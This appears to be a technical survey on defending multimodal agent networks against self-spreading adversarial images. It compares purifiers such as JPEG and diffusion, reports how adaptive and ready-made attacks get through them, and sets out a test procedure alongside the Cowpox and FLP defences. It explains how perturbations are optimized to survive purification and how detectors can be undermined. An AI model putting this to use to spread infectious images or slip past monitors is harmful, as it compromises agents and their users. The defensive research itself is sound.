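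JPEG almost entirely removed the effect of the ready-made attack (third column of figures). When the attacker prepared for JPEG, the attack regained a little under half of its original effect on Qwen3-VL and EvoCUA, and just under a fifth on the other two models. JPEG therefore gave real protection against this adaptive attacker, but much less than against the ready-made attack.

Choosing one product out of five resembles choosing one picture from an album of five, so these percentages can be related to spread. Once albums are full, each chat copies one picture and deletes another, so the average picture is copied once before it is deleted. An image spreads only if agents pick it more often than that, which means more than once in B chats for an album of B pictures. For an album of five, the threshold for the transmission rate is therefore 20%. If agents chose pictures to forward the way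 these models chose products, most of the unprepared images would be close to the threshold, and all the prepared ones would be clearly above it. The comparison is rough because retrieval in *Agent Smith* uses CLIP, not the vision-language model.

Seip and Hein also tested random noise, but only on adversarial images that had not been optimized to survive it. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels left most of the attack intact, and 8 levels reduced it almost to chance. They point out that the other transforms they tried, including JPEG and blur, are deterministic, so an attacker can build them into the optimization. Expectation over transformation is designed to handle random transforms such as noise, so the result at 8 levels doesn't show whether noise would stop an attacker who prepares for it.

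They add that an attacker can test several images and release only the best one, so average success rates understate the risk.

The second comparison comes from *DRIFT*, in which a small sticker on a robot's gripper disrupts the model that controls the robot. Without compression, the sticker made the robot fail nearly every task it could otherwise do. At JPEG quality 50, preparing the sticker for compression raised its success rate from 2% to 28.7%. If these were transmission rates in a network with ten-picture albums, the filter would comfortably meet the threshold at 2%, but 28.7% would be almost three times the threshold.

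*DRIFT* also shows how much the result depends on the quality setting and the task. At quality 75 and above, the unprepared sticker still ruined 75% to 100% of tasks in two of the four test collections. At quality 50 and below, it mostly failed in three collections, but in the fourth, which has long tasks, it succeeded 16% to 21% of the time even at quality 10. A long task gives the sticker more chances to cause a mistake. An infectious image also gets repeated chances when an agent holds it for 20 rounds, so a single-exchange test can miss a risk that builds up over time.

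### Attacks that survive without preparation

Some recent attacks get through purifiers that the attackers never considered. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents one called PRAF-Attack, which changes each colour value in an image by up to 16/255 so that models describe it as a different image that the attacker chose. The attackers optimize the image on a handful of public encoders, mostly versions of CLIP, then try it on models whose internals they can't access.

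The table compares it with four earlier attacks of the same type. The figures are averages over four open models and 1,000 pairs of pictures.

| Attack | Year | No purifier | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 2025 | 60.7% | 40.8% | 13.8% |
| FOA | 2025 | 64.5% | 44.7% | 16.9% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 2026 | 77.6% | 58.2% | 34.5% |
| MPCAttack | 2026 | 81.8% | 67.8% | 37.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | 2026 | 88.6% | 70.1% | 42.7% |

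A defender who had tested DiffPure with M-Attack in 2025 would have measured an attack success rate of about 14%. A year later, three times as many attacks got through the same purifier, although none had been tuned to it. Ready-made tests therefore go out of date even if no attacker studies the purifier.

Wang and colleagues say the perturbation survives JPEG compression because the attack first matches a coarse version of the target picture and adds detail later. Much of the perturbation is therefore in the image's broad structure, which JPEG preserves.

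The comparison doesn't report the JPEG quality or the amount of noise in DiffPure, so it can't show whether a stronger setting would have worked. The success criterion is also lenient: a language model rated the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as a success. Raising that threshold to 0.9 lowers the success rate without a purifier from 86% to 15% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models tested.

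A rough match may be enough for retrieval, though, because CLIP computes the retrieval score from the same kind of features that PRAF-Attack manipulates. Without any access to the commercial models, PRAF-Attack also succeeded on 61% of pictures with GPT-5.4 and 77% with Claude 4.7. The shopping attack, which depends on the model's inner attention, stayed near chance on the two small commercial models that Seip and Hein tried. Both results suggest that an attack on general image features is more likely to keep working when the model or the pixels change than an attack on one precise behaviour.

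*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the change be small. Its attack, DURA, uses a diffusion model to generate a patch that looks like an ordinary picture and makes a robot perform an action the attacker chose, such as standing still. After JPEG compression at quality 10, robots failed 90% of their tasks with one control model and 100% with another. Reduced bit depth and added noise left the failure rate at 98% to 100%.

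Without a patch or compression, the robots failed 23% and 14% of tasks. These rates are an imperfect baseline, because compression at quality 10 leaves a very crude picture and might cause failures on its own. The test in *DRIFT* avoided this by comparing attacked and clean runs at the same quality. But Han and colleagues also counted how often the robot carried out the attacker's chosen action. That share fell most at quality 10 and under the coarsest bit depth, but it stayed close to its level without a defence, so most of the effect survived compression.

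DURA shows a limit of purification in general, because the visible content is itself the attack. Han and colleagues did not test a diffusion purifier, but one would probably keep much of the patch, since a similar kind of model generated it to look natural. No infectious image of this type is known, but a defender should still include a natural-looking attack in the test, so that the result doesn't depend on assuming that every attack resembles noise.

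### The dispute over diffusion purifiers

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against attackers who knew about it, and the later dispute is about how good those attacks were. Diffusion purifiers are hard to attack well. The attacker has to calculate how each pixel affects the result through many denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and repeat the calculation many times for each image because the added noise is random. If an evaluator simplifies the calculation or repeats it fewer times, the attack is weaker and the purifier scores better.

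Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, analysed the existing test methods and recommended a more reliable one. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack that tries to disrupt the denoising at intermediate steps as well as at the end. It reduces memory use by processing the steps in segments, and it outperformed earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin. *ADBM* then calculated each pixel's effect through the whole purifier, averaged over many random draws, and added computation until the attack's success rate stopped rising.

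The table shows how the estimate for DiffPure fell on CIFAR-10.

| Evaluation | Limit on the perturbation | Attacked pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 8/255 per colour value | 71% |
| Lee and Kim's method, as reported in *ADBM* | 8/255 per colour value | 51% |
| *ADBM*'s own attack | 8/255 per colour value | 46% |
| DiffBreak, as reported in *TARO* | Visual similarity to the original | 0% |

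The first three rows are for the same defence and the same budget, so the drop from 71% to 46% reflects better testing. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats the original figure as an overestimate and names gradient masking through randomness as a concern. At 46% accuracy, the purifier stops only about half of the attacks, but this is still far better than an undefended classifier would do.

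The last row covers a different kind of perturbation. DiffBreak (Kassis and colleagues, 2025) spreads smooth changes across the picture and limits them by how similar the result looks to the original, not by a fixed amount per pixel. *TARO* (2026) tested it on a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and on a purifier that denoises in a single step, and neither labelled any attacked picture correctly. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that smooth perturbations largely survive denoising.

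*TARO* proposes a new purifier and reports that it and another recent method, AAOpt, remain substantially more accurate under the same attack. The test used only 64 pictures and three repetitions because each attack takes so much computation. These results should be treated with caution because DiffPure also scored well in its developers' own adaptive test, but its score fell once other groups tested it.

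All of these figures come from classifiers, where the attacker wins by causing any wrong label. Making a model write a chosen sentence is harder, so a purifier might do better against infectious images than 46% suggests. Existing tests on vision-language models can't settle this. Fu and colleagues' adaptive test of DiffCAP skipped the compute-heavy calculation through the denoising steps, so the attacker had only approximate directions. No known test applies the full calculation to a diffusion purifier protecting a model that writes text, and none measures retrieval.

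### A test procedure for defenders

The following procedure arranges these lessons into steps. It assumes a copy of the agent network that is isolated from the live system but has the same models, retrieval encoder, image software and album size.

1. **Measure the baselines.** Run ordinary pictures through the system with and without the purifier, and run the attack images without it. The attack has to work at this stage, or its failure later will mean nothing. The ordinary pictures show how often agents retrieve a harmless image and how many errors the purifier causes by itself.
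2. **Test ready-made attacks.** Use several, including a recent one that changes coarse structure, one confined to the border and one that looks natural. If any of them gets through often enough to spread, the purifier needs changing before anyone spends effort on adaptive attacks.
3. **Test adaptive attacks.** The testers should have full knowledge of the purifier and should include all of it in the optimization, random choices as well. They should increase the effort until the success rate stops rising, as in *ADBM*.
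4. **Follow the image over several hops.** Store and forward it exactly as the live system does, and record the results at each hop.
5. **Measure retrieval and output separately.** Count how often the retrieval program picks the purified image for realistic plans, and how often the model then produces the target output.
6. **Run the whole network.** Start with several carriers and continue well beyond 32 rounds.

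Two checks help expose a weak adaptive attack. The attack should succeed at least as often as ready-made ones, since its designers know about the purifier. Its success rate should also rise towards 100% as the permitted change to the image grows, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image entirely. If either check fails, the attack is probably faulty, and the purifier's good score is weak evidence that it can withstand informed attackers.

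Step 3 takes specialist skill and a lot of computation, so some operators can't carry it out. An operator who skips it should treat the ready-made result as the best case and plan for images that get through.

### From survival to a transmission rate

The retrieval count leads directly to the transmission rate. Let r be the share of plans for which the retrieval program picks the purified attack image, and r₀ the share for which it picks the same image without purification. If the purifier covers a share k of all transfers, and agents meet at random, the transmission rate is roughly

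β = k·r + (1 − k)·r₀.

If each album holds B pictures, each early carrier creates about β × B new carriers. The infection dies out if this number is below one.

The next table uses invented figures to show how to read a result. They assume ten-picture albums, 1,000 plans per image and a purifier that is applied to every transfer.

| Image | Retrieved | Target output | New carriers per carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
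| Ordinary pictures, purified | 10% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Attack image, no purifier | 96% | 94% | 9.6 |
| Ready-made attack, purified | 7% | 1% | 0.7 |
| Adaptive attack, average of 20 images | 14% | 3% | 1.4 |
| Adaptive attack, most durable image | 38% | 6% | 3.8 |
| The same image after five hops | 35% | 4% | 3.5 |

The purifier passes on the ready-made result. Agents pick the attack image less often than an ordinary picture, so it should disappear. But the margin is small. If 5% of transfers bypassed the purifier, β would be 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 0.96, or about 0.11, and the infection would slowly grow.

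The purifier should be judged by the most durable adaptive image. This image creates almost four new carriers at first, and five hops barely weaken it, as expected with a fixed transform. With β at 0.35, the number of carriers would double about every four or five rounds early on. By the album formula, about 98% of agents would end up with the image.

The output column alone would hide this, since only about 4% of agents would misbehave in any round.

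Sample size matters most near the threshold. If the tester had used 100 plans instead of 1,000 and found the ready-made image picked 7 times, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 14%, a range that includes the 10% limit. With 70 out of 1,000, the range is about 6% to 9%. The number of images also matters, because a patient attacker will make more than 20. Even if none of 20 adaptive images survives, as many as one in seven such images might.

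In this example the operator could strengthen the purifier or shrink the albums. Albums of two pictures would raise the threshold to 50%, but the measured 35% would no longer apply, because agents would choose between the adversarial image and one other picture instead of nine, and would pick it more often. A stronger purifier would also need a new adaptive test, because the testers optimized the existing images against the old setting.

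## What purification costs in image quality, time and money

A stronger purifier stops more attacks but also does more damage to harmless images, which make up nearly all of the traffic. If one image in 10,000 is malicious, a purifier that causes one extra mistake per 100 harmless images causes about 100 mistakes for every attack image it processes. Purification can still be worthwhile, because a single infectious image can reach every agent, but the defender has to measure the damage before choosing the purifier's strength.

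### Three measures of fidelity

Fidelity is how much of an image's usable content remains after purification. The simplest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the average squared change per colour value (MSE, for mean squared error):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better. An attack that moves every colour value by 8 levels has an MSE of 64, which gives 30.1 dB. A change of 16 levels gives 24.0 dB. The table compares these values with those for the changes a purifier makes by itself. The JPEG rows assume a picture with strong detail in all 64 patterns of every block, which spreads the rounding errors evenly over each step. Most photographs lose much less quality than these rows show.

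| Change to the picture | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, 8 levels everywhere | 64 | 30.1 dB |
| Attack, 16 levels everywhere | 256 | 24.0 dB |
| Added noise, about 5 levels | 25 | 34.2 dB |
| Added noise, about 13 levels | 169 | 25.9 dB |
| Colour values rounded to 16 levels | 24 | 34.3 dB |
| JPEG quality 75, very detailed picture | 94 | 28.4 dB |
| JPEG quality 50, very detailed picture | 375 | 22.4 dB |

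A purifier can introduce errors as large as the perturbation it is meant to disable. The purified image may therefore be no closer to the clean original than the attacked image was, even if the attack no longer works.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures window by window. With m for the mean brightness in each window, s² for the variance and c for the covariance between the two windows, it is

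SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + a)(2c + b) / ((m₁² + m₂² + a)(s₁² + s₂² + b)),

where a and b are small constants. A value of 1 means that the windows are identical. Unlike PSNR, SSIM depends on what surrounds a change. With the usual constants, random changes of 8 levels give about 0.48 in a blank area, where they are easy to see, and about 0.99 in dense foliage, where they are not.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both pictures through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal features. Its developers fitted it to people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Lower values are better.

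### Why task accuracy matters more

All three measures can miss a detail that an agent needs. Suppose a purifier turns a 3 into an 8 on a web page of 960 by 540 pixels, changing 40 pixels by 200 levels each. The PSNR is 43 dB, far better than in any row of the table, but the agent may now pay the wrong amount. A horizontal flip, by contrast, gives a very poor PSNR even though it keeps every colour value.

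*VLIC* (2025), a paper on image compression, notes that PSNR and SSIM often contradict people's judgements of quality. Even a measure that matched those judgements would not be enough, because models and people have trouble with different changes. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of distortion to the pictures in MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Darkening the pictures heavily lowered the accuracy of nine open models by 1.6 percentage points on average. The mildest setting of "glass blur", which displaces pixels slightly as textured glass would, lowered it by 8.1 points.

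The best image-quality measure also varies with the task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, compared image-quality measures with vision-language models' scores on more than a million compressed pictures. PSNR best tracked the scores for reading text. For general questions about a scene, one of two measures that compare textures or overall image statistics usually tracked the scores best. A defender can use PSNR to catch gross mistakes, such as a wrong colour setting, but should choose the purifier by how well the agents perform their own tasks on the purified images.

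### Clicking on the right part of a screen

*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) measured this for two open models, OS-Atlas and UGround, which take a screenshot and an instruction and output the coordinates to click. The test set has 1,272 tasks from desktop, web and mobile screens. One attack is meant to make the click miss the right item, and another to redirect it to an item the attacker has chosen. Both can change each colour value by up to 16/255.

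| Model and purifier | Correct clicks, clean screens | Clicks made to miss | Clicks redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG quality 75 | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, slight blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG quality 75 | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, slight blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

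With the same JPEG setting, OS-Atlas completed about 63 fewer tasks, while UGround completed only about 10 fewer. A defender therefore can't estimate the loss for one model from a test on another, even if both do the same job.

The purifier probably causes some of the remaining misses under attack. Ran and Zhao attacked only screenshots that the model had handled correctly without a purifier. On OS-Atlas, JPEG compression alone would make the model fail on at least 6% of those screenshots, which could account for almost a third of the 19.61% miss rate. The attackers also hadn't designed their images to withstand compression or blur, so the low redirection rates are a best case for the defense.

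A loss of five points per click compounds over a longer task. If a task needs ten correct clicks, OS-Atlas would finish 18% of tasks without JPEG and 10% with it, assuming that mistakes are independent and the agent can't recover from them. Under the same assumptions, UGround would fall from 29% to 26%.

### Small text, documents and charts

In Saxena and colleagues' tests on ordinary pictures, JPEG compression lowered the average MMBench accuracy of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 model families by only 0.2 to 0.6 points at all three strengths. The strongest downsampling lowered accuracy by 5 points for Qwen3-VL and 10 for InternVL3.5. Horizontal flips lowered it by an average of 7 points across nine models, and the strongest upsampling setting lowered it by 26 to 34. If a purifier shrinks a picture and then enlarges it, the enlarging step needs to be tested separately.

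Text degrades sooner, as the DiffCAP tests on LLaVA showed. Shrinking images causes a similar problem with documents. In *PaperScorer* (2026), which predicts whether a conference will accept a research paper, a model could transcribe about 80% of a paper's content word for word from separate page images. When the researchers tiled ten pages into one image of 2380 by 1512 pixels, this fell to about 30%. The accuracy of acceptance predictions fell only from 68.3% to 66.1% when a model was trained on the tiled images. An agent could probably sort such images by document type but could not copy invoice numbers from them.

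A model that can transcribe the text in an image can't necessarily use it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports that models recognize more of the text in an image than they can use to answer questions, that this gap depends on resolution, and that it closes when the model receives the evidence in words. Tests of purified documents should therefore include questions that require the text. If the sender already has the text in digital form, it can send that with the image, and the purifier can then purify the image more strongly.

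Stronger models do not necessarily tolerate degraded images better. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested whether models could identify the font of a text. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the three models on clean images, but it lost 17 points under blur and 10 under JPEG compression, which was tested down to quality 10. GPT-5.2 improved from 53.5% to 61.8% with mild JPEG compression. Recognition of the text's colour stayed above 90% even in badly degraded images. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that differences between JPEG quality settings of 70 and above, which people can hardly see, were enough to change the ranking of models on tasks such as judging which of two marked points is closer.

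There is less evidence on charts. The MMBench category for structured images, which includes charts and tables, had one of the three largest losses in Saxena and colleagues' study, averaging 4.8 points. But that average covers all the distortions, most of which no purifier would use. None of these studies measured medical scans separately. A purifier could remove a faint shadow that matters for a diagnosis, so nobody should use a purified scan for diagnosis until specialists have compared it with the original.

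### Plausible letters and faces from generative models

Heavy JPEG compression makes a number blurred or blocky, and an agent may report that it is unreadable. A diffusion purifier is generative, so it can replace the number with a different one that looks sharp, with no visible sign of the error.

The closest large-scale evidence comes from generative codecs, compression methods that store very little of a picture and use a generative model to fill in the rest. Zhang and colleagues compared RDEIC, a codec built on a diffusion model, with ELIC, a neural codec designed to reproduce pixels accurately. On general questions about scenes, RDEIC lowered the score of the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 2 points, and ELIC lowered it by 4. But on OCRBench, a text-reading test with 1,000 questions, the model gave about 400 fewer correct answers with RDEIC and about 87 fewer with ELIC.

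Much of that gap arose because the RDEIC files were much smaller. When the files were nearly the same size, an older model, Qwen-Chat-7B, scored totals of 327 and 336 on OCRBench with the two codecs. With RDEIC, it read more isolated words correctly (151 against 138) but extracted fewer facts from forms and receipts (24 against 43). That pattern would fit a codec that draws clear letters but gets some wrong, although the study did not check individual characters.

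Heavier compression also hurt face recognition more than scene recognition. As the RDEIC files shrank from 0.12 to 0.03 bits per pixel, Qwen-Chat-7B's score for recognizing celebrities fell from 121 to 84 out of 200, while its score for recognizing scenes stayed at about 164. With JPEG, the celebrity score fell from 77 to 52 and the scene score from 163 to 146.

These codecs had far less information than a purifier, which starts from the whole picture, and the JPEG files in the study had a quality of 1 to 6. The losses are therefore much larger than a defender should expect. The study is useful mainly as a warning to check numbers, names and faces.

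Retraining the model can also recover part of the loss. Zhang and colleagues used compressed pictures to retrain the part of Qwen2.5-VL that reads images. JPEG compression had lowered the model's score from 86 to 50 on a test of whether particular objects appear in a picture, and retraining raised it to 79. An operator who controls the agents' model could retrain it on purified pictures in the same way. The attack tests would then have to be rerun, since the attacker would face a different model.

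### Loss over repeated hops

When an image is compressed repeatedly at the same JPEG setting, the first pass does most of the damage. After that pass, every coefficient is a multiple of its step size. Decoding rounds each pixel to a whole number, which typically shifts a coefficient by less than 0.5. At quality 75 the smallest brightness step is about 5, so only a shift of more than 2.5 would move a brightness coefficient to another multiple. Rounding in the colour layers and at pure black or white can cause small further changes, but the image settles after a few passes.

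This works only if all agents use the same encoder and settings and the pixels stay in place between passes. If one agent uses quality 75 and the next uses 80, they round to different multiples, which adds new error. Resizing the image between passes also adds error.

Resizing to a fixed maximum size also stops changing the image after one pass, but resizing by a fixed factor shrinks it at every hop. With a factor of 0.9, an image 1,000 pixels wide is 590 pixels wide after five hops and 349 after ten. Letters that were 12 pixels tall are then about 4 pixels tall. The purifier should therefore use a maximum size rather than a scale factor.

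Random resizing and fresh noise add more error at each hop. If these errors are independent and equal in size, the PSNR after n hops is 10 · log₁₀(n) dB lower than after one. A purifier that gives 35 dB after one hop would give about 28 dB after five and 25 dB after ten.

With a diffusion purifier, invented details are a bigger concern than the average error. If one pass gets a digit wrong, the next pass starts from the wrong digit and cannot restore the right one. If purification at each hop had a 2% chance of corrupting an account number, the number would have an 18% chance of being wrong after ten hops. The 2% is hypothetical, because the diffusion studies purified each picture only once.

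### Purifying once or at every hop

Purifying each picture only once, when it enters the network, avoids this loss. But a hijacked agent inside the network can alter a purified picture or create a new one, and nothing checks it afterwards.

A defender can combine the two approaches by keeping a list of files that have already been purified. The entry purifier computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any byte of the file changes, for each file it produces and stores it in a list that agents can read but not edit. A receiver accepts a file unchanged if its hash is on the list and purifies it otherwise. Harmless pictures then lose quality only once, and an attacker who alters one has to get past the purifier again. Skipping the repeat purification gives up almost no protection if the transform is fixed, but if it is random, the defender loses an extra chance to disrupt an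 attack at each hop.

The operator may also want to keep the original, for example to check a disputed number or to purify the picture again with a better method. The original must stay in separate storage that neither the agents' models nor the retrieval encoder can read. Making a new purified copy from the original for every hop would stop quality loss from building up, but each hop would start from the attacker's exact pixels. It is safer for all agents to share one purified copy.

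### Signatures, watermarks and protective perturbations

Purification removes some things that people put into images on purpose. A digital signature on a file becomes invalid if any byte changes, so even lossless re-encoding breaks it. Stripping the metadata also removes signed records of where a picture came from. The purifier can check these signatures before it converts the file and pass the result on in a separate, signed note.

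An invisible watermark is harder to preserve because it is a faint pattern in the pixels, much like an adversarial perturbation. Designers usually build watermarks to survive ordinary compression and resizing, but diffusion purification is more likely to destroy them because it rebuilds the whole picture.

Some perturbations protect the people in a photo. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes vision-language models less likely to mention a person's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight, and more likely to refuse direct questions about these traits. It changes each colour value by up to 26/255. The table shows how well it worked on LLaVA-1.5 after common transforms.

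| Transform | Reduction in mentions of personal traits | Direct questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| Resize to 0.9 | 57.1% | 71.2% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 50.5% | 44.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 29.4% | 23.7% |

With unprotected photos, the model refused 2.8% of the questions. JPEG at quality 90 therefore kept 84% of the reduction in mentions, and quality 50 kept 49%. An agent network that compresses pictures at quality 50 would undo much of the protection the uploader had chosen. The operator can partly compensate by instructing the agents not to describe such traits.

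The same figures also count against purification as a defence. PrivMark steers a model's answers through small pixel changes, as an attack would, and Xing and colleagues leave training it to withstand transforms to future work. Even so, it kept almost all of its effect after resizing and half after strong compression. By contrast, the success rate of Li and colleagues' jailbreak image fell from 92% to 10% under a similar resize. A purifier can't keep helpful perturbations and remove harmful ones, because the difference lies in what they make the model do.

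### A time and money budget

If 128 agents chat in pairs and each chat passes on one image, as in *Agent Smith*, they pass on 64 images per round and 4,096 in 64 rounds. The table shows how long one machine would take to purify them one after another. The JPEG figure assumes 5 milliseconds per image, and the others use the speeds measured in the diffusion studies.

| Purifier | Time per image | 64 rounds |
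|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5 milliseconds (assumed) | 20 seconds |
| Fast diffusion | 1 second | 68 minutes |
| DiffPure | 2.3 seconds | 2.6 hours |
| Diffusion with 200 steps, full web page | 46 seconds | 52 hours |

Even the fast diffusion purifier would take about a minute per round, and the last pair in the queue would wait that long for its picture. Using eight graphics processors would cut the wait to eight seconds at the same total cost.

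Purification costs little per image. If a data-centre graphics processor rents for $3 an hour, a method that takes one second per image costs less than a tenth of a cent per image, or about $830 for a million images. A method that takes 46 seconds per image would cost about $38,000 for a million. JPEG compression runs on an ordinary processor and would take less than an hour and a half to process a million images.

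Purifying each picture only once saves most of this in a closed network. The 128 agents start with ten pictures each, so there are at most 1,280 different files. Fast diffusion would purify them all in 21 minutes, and every later transfer would need only a hash check. The saving is much smaller in a network that constantly takes in new screenshots, because few of them are identical.

### Choosing a strength for each type of image

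No single purification setting suits both photos and invoices, so a defender may want several. The agents' software should choose between them based on how an image arrived, for example as a screenshot the agent took itself, or on the task it belongs to. If the software chose by the image's appearance or label, an attacker could add a few lines of text to an infectious photo so that it gets the weaker purification meant for documents.

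For each type, the defender finds the weakest setting that keeps the transmission rate below the threshold in adaptive tests. The defender then runs the agents' own tasks on clean pictures with that setting and compares the loss in performance with a limit fixed in advance. The table gives suggested starting points.

| Image type | First setting to test | What to measure on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
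| Everyday photos | Diffusion with a fixed noise level near 0.2 | Captions and general questions |
| Screenshots | The same, in tiles at full resolution | Correct clicks, also over whole tasks |
| Documents | The same as for screenshots, with the text sent separately | Exact names, dates and amounts |
| Charts | JPEG at full resolution, with the data sent separately | Values read from the chart |
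| Photos that identify a person | JPEG, no generative purifier | Correct matches |
| Medical scans | No automatic forwarding between agents | Specialists' comparison with the original |

The gentler settings for charts and identity photos are also easier to attack, and an infectious image can spread through a single route if enough copies get through. If no setting for an image type is both strong enough and accurate enough, agents shouldn't pass on images of that type. They can instead send the text, the table of values or the coordinates of a button, and leave the image with the agent that first received it.

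## What to do about images that survive purification

An attacker can try variants in private until one gets past the purifier, so operators also need a way to deal with infectious images already in agents' albums. Researchers have tested two methods in simulated networks. One releases a harmless image that displaces the infectious one, and the other finds suspect images and deletes them. Simpler precautions, such as sending text instead of images, have had less testing but are easier to set up.

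### Cowpox: releasing a competing image

*Cowpox* describes a defence for an operator who controls only a few of the agents. When one of these monitored agents produces harmful output, it creates a "cure", an image that retrieval programs rank above the infectious one. The other agents need no new software, because they pass on the cure the same way they passed on the infectious image.

1. After a chat, a model reads the monitored agent's answer and judges whether it is harmful. The wording of the judging prompt varies at random, which makes the check harder to evade.
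2. If the answer is harmful, the agent makes a cure in one of two ways. It can optimize the infectious image further for its retrieval score alone, which in practice removes the harmful effect. Or it can take a harmless picture and perturb it until it outscores the infectious image.
3. The agent replaces the infectious image in its album with the cure.
4. In later chats, its partners store the cure. If a partner already holds the infectious image, the cure outranks it there too, and the partner starts to pass on the cure instead.

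A cured agent may therefore still have the infectious image in its album, and it stays well only while the cure scores higher.

Two probabilities determine whether the network recovers. Let ε be the chance that an agent with the cure converts an infected partner, and η the chance that an infected agent converts a partner with the cure. If r is the share of infected agents and k the share with the cure, the model is

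dr/dt = ½[βr(1 − r − k) − (ε − η)rk]

dk/dt = ½[εk(1 − r − k) + (ε − η)rk].

If ε is larger than η, neither term in the second equation can be negative, so the cure spreads until every agent has it and the infection disappears. For ε to be larger, the cure must outscore the infectious image, on average, for the plans that infected agents write. The proof assumes that agents never lose either image and remember every chat, whereas the simulated agents kept ten images and three chats.

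The condition doesn't limit how many agents become infected before the cure spreads. With ε = 0.9 and η = 0.1, for example, the cure would need about 12 rounds to spread from one agent to half of a fully infected network of 128. It can't start spreading until the infectious image reaches a monitored agent and causes an answer that the detector recognizes.

The main simulation had 128 agents running LLaVA-1.5, four of which were monitored. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for cures made from the infectious image and the second is for cures made from a harmless picture.

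| Attack budget | Highest share infected in one round | Infected in round 32 | Infected in round 50 | Infected at least once by round 32 | Infected in round 50 without Cowpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, 6 pixels | 74% / 73% | 55% / 58% | 3% / 3% | 91% / 90% | 94% |
| Border, 8 pixels | 76% / 78% | 63% / 64% | 2% / 0% | 91% / 92% | 99% |
| Whole image, 8/255 | 55% / 55% | 51% / 52% | 3% / 1% | 84% / 84% | 97% |
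| Whole image, 16/255 | 69% / 71% | 58% / 56% | 2% / 3% | 90% / 91% | 94% |

Nearly all agents behaved normally by round 50, but most had misbehaved at some point. That may be tolerable if the harmful output is an insult, but a command that deletes files or transfers money needs only one infected round to do damage. Increasing the number of monitored agents from 1 to 16 reduced the peak infection rate from 100% to about 40%.

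The detector was the same small model that the agents used. With one check per answer, it judged 84.7% of test outputs correctly, with 2.8% false alarms and 12.5% misses. With three checks, any one of which could raise the alarm, accuracy rose to 89.1% and misses fell to 3.0%, but false alarms rose to 7.9%. Each set of figures adds up to 100%, so the error figures appear to be shares of all outputs, not separate rates for harmless and harmful ones. If half of the outputs were harmful, the detector missed 25% of the harmful ones with one check and 6% with three.

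*Cowpox* argues that missed detections matter little, because a monitored agent usually encounters the infectious image several times. But a purifier can undermine this by suppressing harmful answers without stopping transmission. Suppose the detector misses a quarter of harmful answers, and the purifier cuts the share of a carrier's answers that are harmful from 95% to 5%. A monitored carrier would then give about 27 answers, on average, before the detector flagged one, instead of one or two. Operators who use both a purifier and a detector should also watch for images that agents retrieve unusually often.

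The purifier may also damage the cure, which, like an infectious image, depends on a small perturbation to raise its retrieval score. An infectious image that survives purification would then outrank the damaged cure. The operator can design the cure to survive purification, as an adaptive attacker does with an infectious image, but nobody appears to have tested a cure and a purifier together.

In the adaptive test, the attacker obtained the cure, optimized it into a new infectious image and released it in round 65. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. *Cowpox* explains that the attacker has a harder task, because the new image has to outscore the cure and also cause harmful output, while a cure only needs a high score. This suggests that the defender can usually find a better cure, but each new infectious image still spreads until a monitored agent detects it. The test covered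 only one counter-attack, and the attacker didn't try to evade the detector.

Cures can also make agents' conversations repetitive, because agents tend to retrieve the same one or two cures. When a cure starts from a harmless picture, the content of the infected picture is lost unless someone kept a copy. The other method preserves more of that content. In a test with 200 pictures, agents' answers about the cured images had a word-overlap score of 0.82 to 0.87 out of 1 with their answers about the originals, compared with about 0.01 for the infectious versions.

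### Foresight-Guided Local Purification: deleting the image

In Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), a defence by Ma and colleagues, "purification" means deleting suspect images from an album, not transforming their pixels. An infected agent typically keeps retrieving the same picture and writing much the same text, whatever it plans to talk about, and FLP relies on this sign of infection.

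Before a real chat, each agent simulates chats with itself. By default it plays four invented characters, or personas, who form two pairs. The agent measures the variety of the retrieved pictures by their entropy,

E = −Σ p · log p,

where p is the share of simulated chats that used a given picture. E is zero if every chat used the same one. The agent also measures how much the texts of the chats differ. If both values fall below thresholds taken from healthy networks, it treats itself as infected.

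The agent then compares the simulated chats with those from the previous round. A sudden change in content suggests that the infectious image has just arrived, so it deletes its newest picture and newest chat record. Otherwise the image has probably been there for some time, and the agent searches the album by repeatedly dividing it in half.

Suppose the infectious image is the seventh of ten. The agent first runs the simulation with only images 1 to 5. The chats vary, so it keeps those five. The chats with images 6 to 10 are monotonous, so it splits that group into 6 to 8 and 9 to 10. Images 9 and 10 pass, but images 6 to 8 fail. The search stops at groups of three or fewer, so the agent deletes all three, even though 6 and 8 were harmless.

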